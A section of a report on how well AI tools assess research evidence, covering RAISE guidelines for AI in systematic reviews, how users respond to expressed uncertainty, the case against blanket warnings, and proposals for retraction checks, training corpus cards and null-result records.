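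Tests of AI on individual parts of assessing evidence give mixed results. One part is judging risk of bias, the chance that a trial's design or conduct distorted its result. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports three tests in which agreement between ChatGPT and human reviewers had a kappa of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement arises because human reviewers also differ among themselves. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* estimates that the model agreed with reviewers more often than some pairs of reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

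Purpose-built tools assess some weaknesses in evidence better than others. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes one that was 97% accurate on imprecision but only 73% on risk of bias. This makes sense because assessing bias takes more judgement than assessing imprecision, which depends mostly on numbers. Another tool scored 0.78 out of 1 on risk of bias and 0.31 on whether results conflicted.

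None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better. Guyatt, whose group is building its own AI tool for GRADE, still expects a person to specify the question, the source of the starting rate, the threshold and much else. He also wants the AI to justify its main decisions so that a human can check them. For now, an advisor helps a manager more by showing the facts behind a grade, such as the number of trials and patients, than by announcing "moderate certainty", because the manager can check those facts.

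### What RAISE asks for

Four organisations that produce systematic reviews have agreed on rules for using AI in their work. In a joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025), Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence commit to the aims of RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations that first appeared in 2024. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it doesn't compromise the review. They remain responsible for the result and must maintain human oversight. They must also declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including a GRADE rating, and give the tool's version, the date, its purpose, the evidence that it works and its limitations.

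Under RAISE, developers should also publish how a tool works, how they tested it and on what data, and where it is likely to be biased. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, turn this into a checklist for choosing a tool. They advise reviewers to consider not proceeding if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, if the performance claims come only from the developer, or if there is no way to audit the output. A general chatbot giving behavioural advice would fail the validation check today, since nobody appears to have published an audit of such advice.

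The rules don't settle how accurate a tool must be, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the field has no consensus on this. They also warn that "Summarisation is not synthesis", which applies directly to an advisor that condenses the top ten search results. Practice lags behind the guidance. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies of these tools rarely included verifiable safeguards.

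RAISE is for people who spend months on a review, but the flu manager may have only an afternoon. The health service could still go through the checklist once, when it chooses a tool, so that each manager doesn't have to. The advisor could list the databases it searched and the date, and make clear that its answer is not a systematic review.

### Whether people listen, and to words or numbers

People rely less on an AI system that expresses doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to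 chance. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people rely too much on confidently phrased answers in more than one language.

Lower reliance helps only if the model expresses doubt where its answer is likely to be wrong, and models do this poorly. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it answered in words. When it gave a score, it did so in 80%, because it nearly always chose the top of the scale.

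Most of the people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these interpretations during one interview. Many also wanted to see sources and to know how the system had produced the percentage.

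A study described in Fortune (2026) by one of its researchers found that chatbots often use terms such as "probably" and "almost certain" for different odds than people do. Developers could correct this by tying a model's hedges to the percentages that people attach to 35 common expressions, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does. The model would still need a sound estimate of the probability to choose the right expression.

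All this favours giving a range for the outcome over stating the model's confidence. "Between 1,000 and 3,600 extra vaccinations" is harder to misread than "80% confident", and models seem better at producing such ranges. In Vivalt's study of economics trials, most models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time. That record is very different from that of the model that was nearly always certain, but the tasks differ, and nobody has tested how managers use such ranges.

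Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single words, for relations between facts and for the whole answer. People were about equally confident in the model's answers in every condition, but they were more confident in their own answers when they saw uncertainty for single words than for relations.

Advisors may also leave out numbers when users most need them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work by Jackson and colleagues in which models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A manager asking for advice during an outbreak might get reassurance instead of a probability range.

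### The case against blanket warnings

A warning under every answer doesn't help a reader tell which answers rest on weak evidence. Suppose half of an advisor's recommendations do. If every recommendation carries the same warning, a manager reading one still knows only that there is a 50% chance its evidence is weak. If the advisor instead flags 80% of the weak recommendations and 20% of the strong ones, that chance is 80% for a flagged recommendation and 20% for an unflagged one.

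A blanket warning can also do harm. Texting 100,000 patients at 5p each costs £5,000. If a vague warning about weak evidence persuades the manager to drop the texts, the health service saves £5,000 but loses about 2,300 vaccinations. The same warning would be useful if it stopped a £2 million programme of phone calls. An advisor should therefore be most cautious where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, and be willing to recommend a cheap, harmless measure on modest evidence. None of these experiments measured how often warnings put people off such measures, so that remains unknown.

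Selective flags can also mislead users, who may assume that anything without a flag is sound. That assumption would often be wrong, because models still miss many findings that later fail to replicate. The safest approach is to describe the evidence briefly for every recommendation. The advisor can keep its standing notice, since new users need to learn that the system makes mistakes of all kinds, including in its flags.

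It is also hard to know whether a better warning works. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested fuller messages about the risks of asking AI about health. Participants read scripted conversations, saw the messages once, and reported how confident they felt about when to rely on AI. People can feel confident about this and still get it wrong, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Someone who sees the same message every working day may also stop reading it.

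### Looking up retractions

Some weaknesses can't be fixed in the wording of an answer, because the advisor never had the information. Retractions are the easiest to fix. The Retraction Watch database has more than 50,000 entries, and a search tool could check every paper against it before citing one. *Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for AI systems:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

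An advisor that recommends signing forms at the top and cites four papers, one of them the retracted insurance study, would score 0.75. An advisor could get a perfect 1 by citing nothing. The score is also uninformative on ordinary questions, where retracted papers are rare, so testers would need to choose topics with known retractions.

There is good evidence that models overlook retractions. Nobody has tested whether the score would improve advice, but checking papers against the database would catch any retraction it lists. Developers of search tools would have to add this check, and journals would have to mark retracted papers promptly. The tools could also check FORRT's atlas of replications, which would help more often because most exaggerated findings are never retracted.

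### Disclosing training sources

*Dead Science Walking* also proposes that conferences and journals require a "training corpus card" with any AI-assisted scientific work. The card would list the system's sources, its cutoff date, how it handles retractions, whether AI-written papers can re-enter the collection, and what share of the recorded claims are null or failed results. Under RAISE, developers should provide much of the same information. Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell reviewers to assume they know nothing about the training data of a tool built on a language model.

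There is no direct evidence that disclosure makes advice more accurate. A card that listed "8% null results" wouldn't show whether those results included the failed trials of flu reminders, or how much weight the model gave them. Disclosure is more useful for tools such as Policy Atlas, which search a known database, because users can find out what is missing from it. The developers of general chatbots would have to make the disclosure themselves, and they have little reason to unless large customers such as governments and health services make it a condition of purchase.

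### Recording null results

A database of null results would address the largest source of inflation, but it is the hardest remedy to build. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a standard record for each result, with the hypothesis, protocol, effect size and its confidence interval, and a link to the registration. Without the interval, an advisor could mistake a small, inconclusive trial for evidence of no effect.

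The most direct evidence that data on failures help a model comes from chemistry. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who added failed reactions to a language model's training data and got better predictions of reaction products. Behavioural trials are noisier, so the benefit may not carry over. Lee proposes, but has not run, a test in which models forecast clinical trials after seeing related successes, related failures or both. He predicts that successes alone would make the forecasts worse. He also warns that publishing many badly described failures could do more harm than leaving them unreported, and wants each record to show whether a study was flawed or was sound but found nothing.

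The average effect in the nudge units' complete records is far lower than in the journals, so an advisor that could search those records would start from a much better prior. Nudge units and health services could release such results now, with no new research.

Academics need stronger incentives to report null results. Lee reports that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results in one set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, and he doubts that this will change unless hiring and promotion committees credit them for reporting failures. Funders could act sooner by withholding the last payment of a grant until the researchers file a record of every trial they ran.
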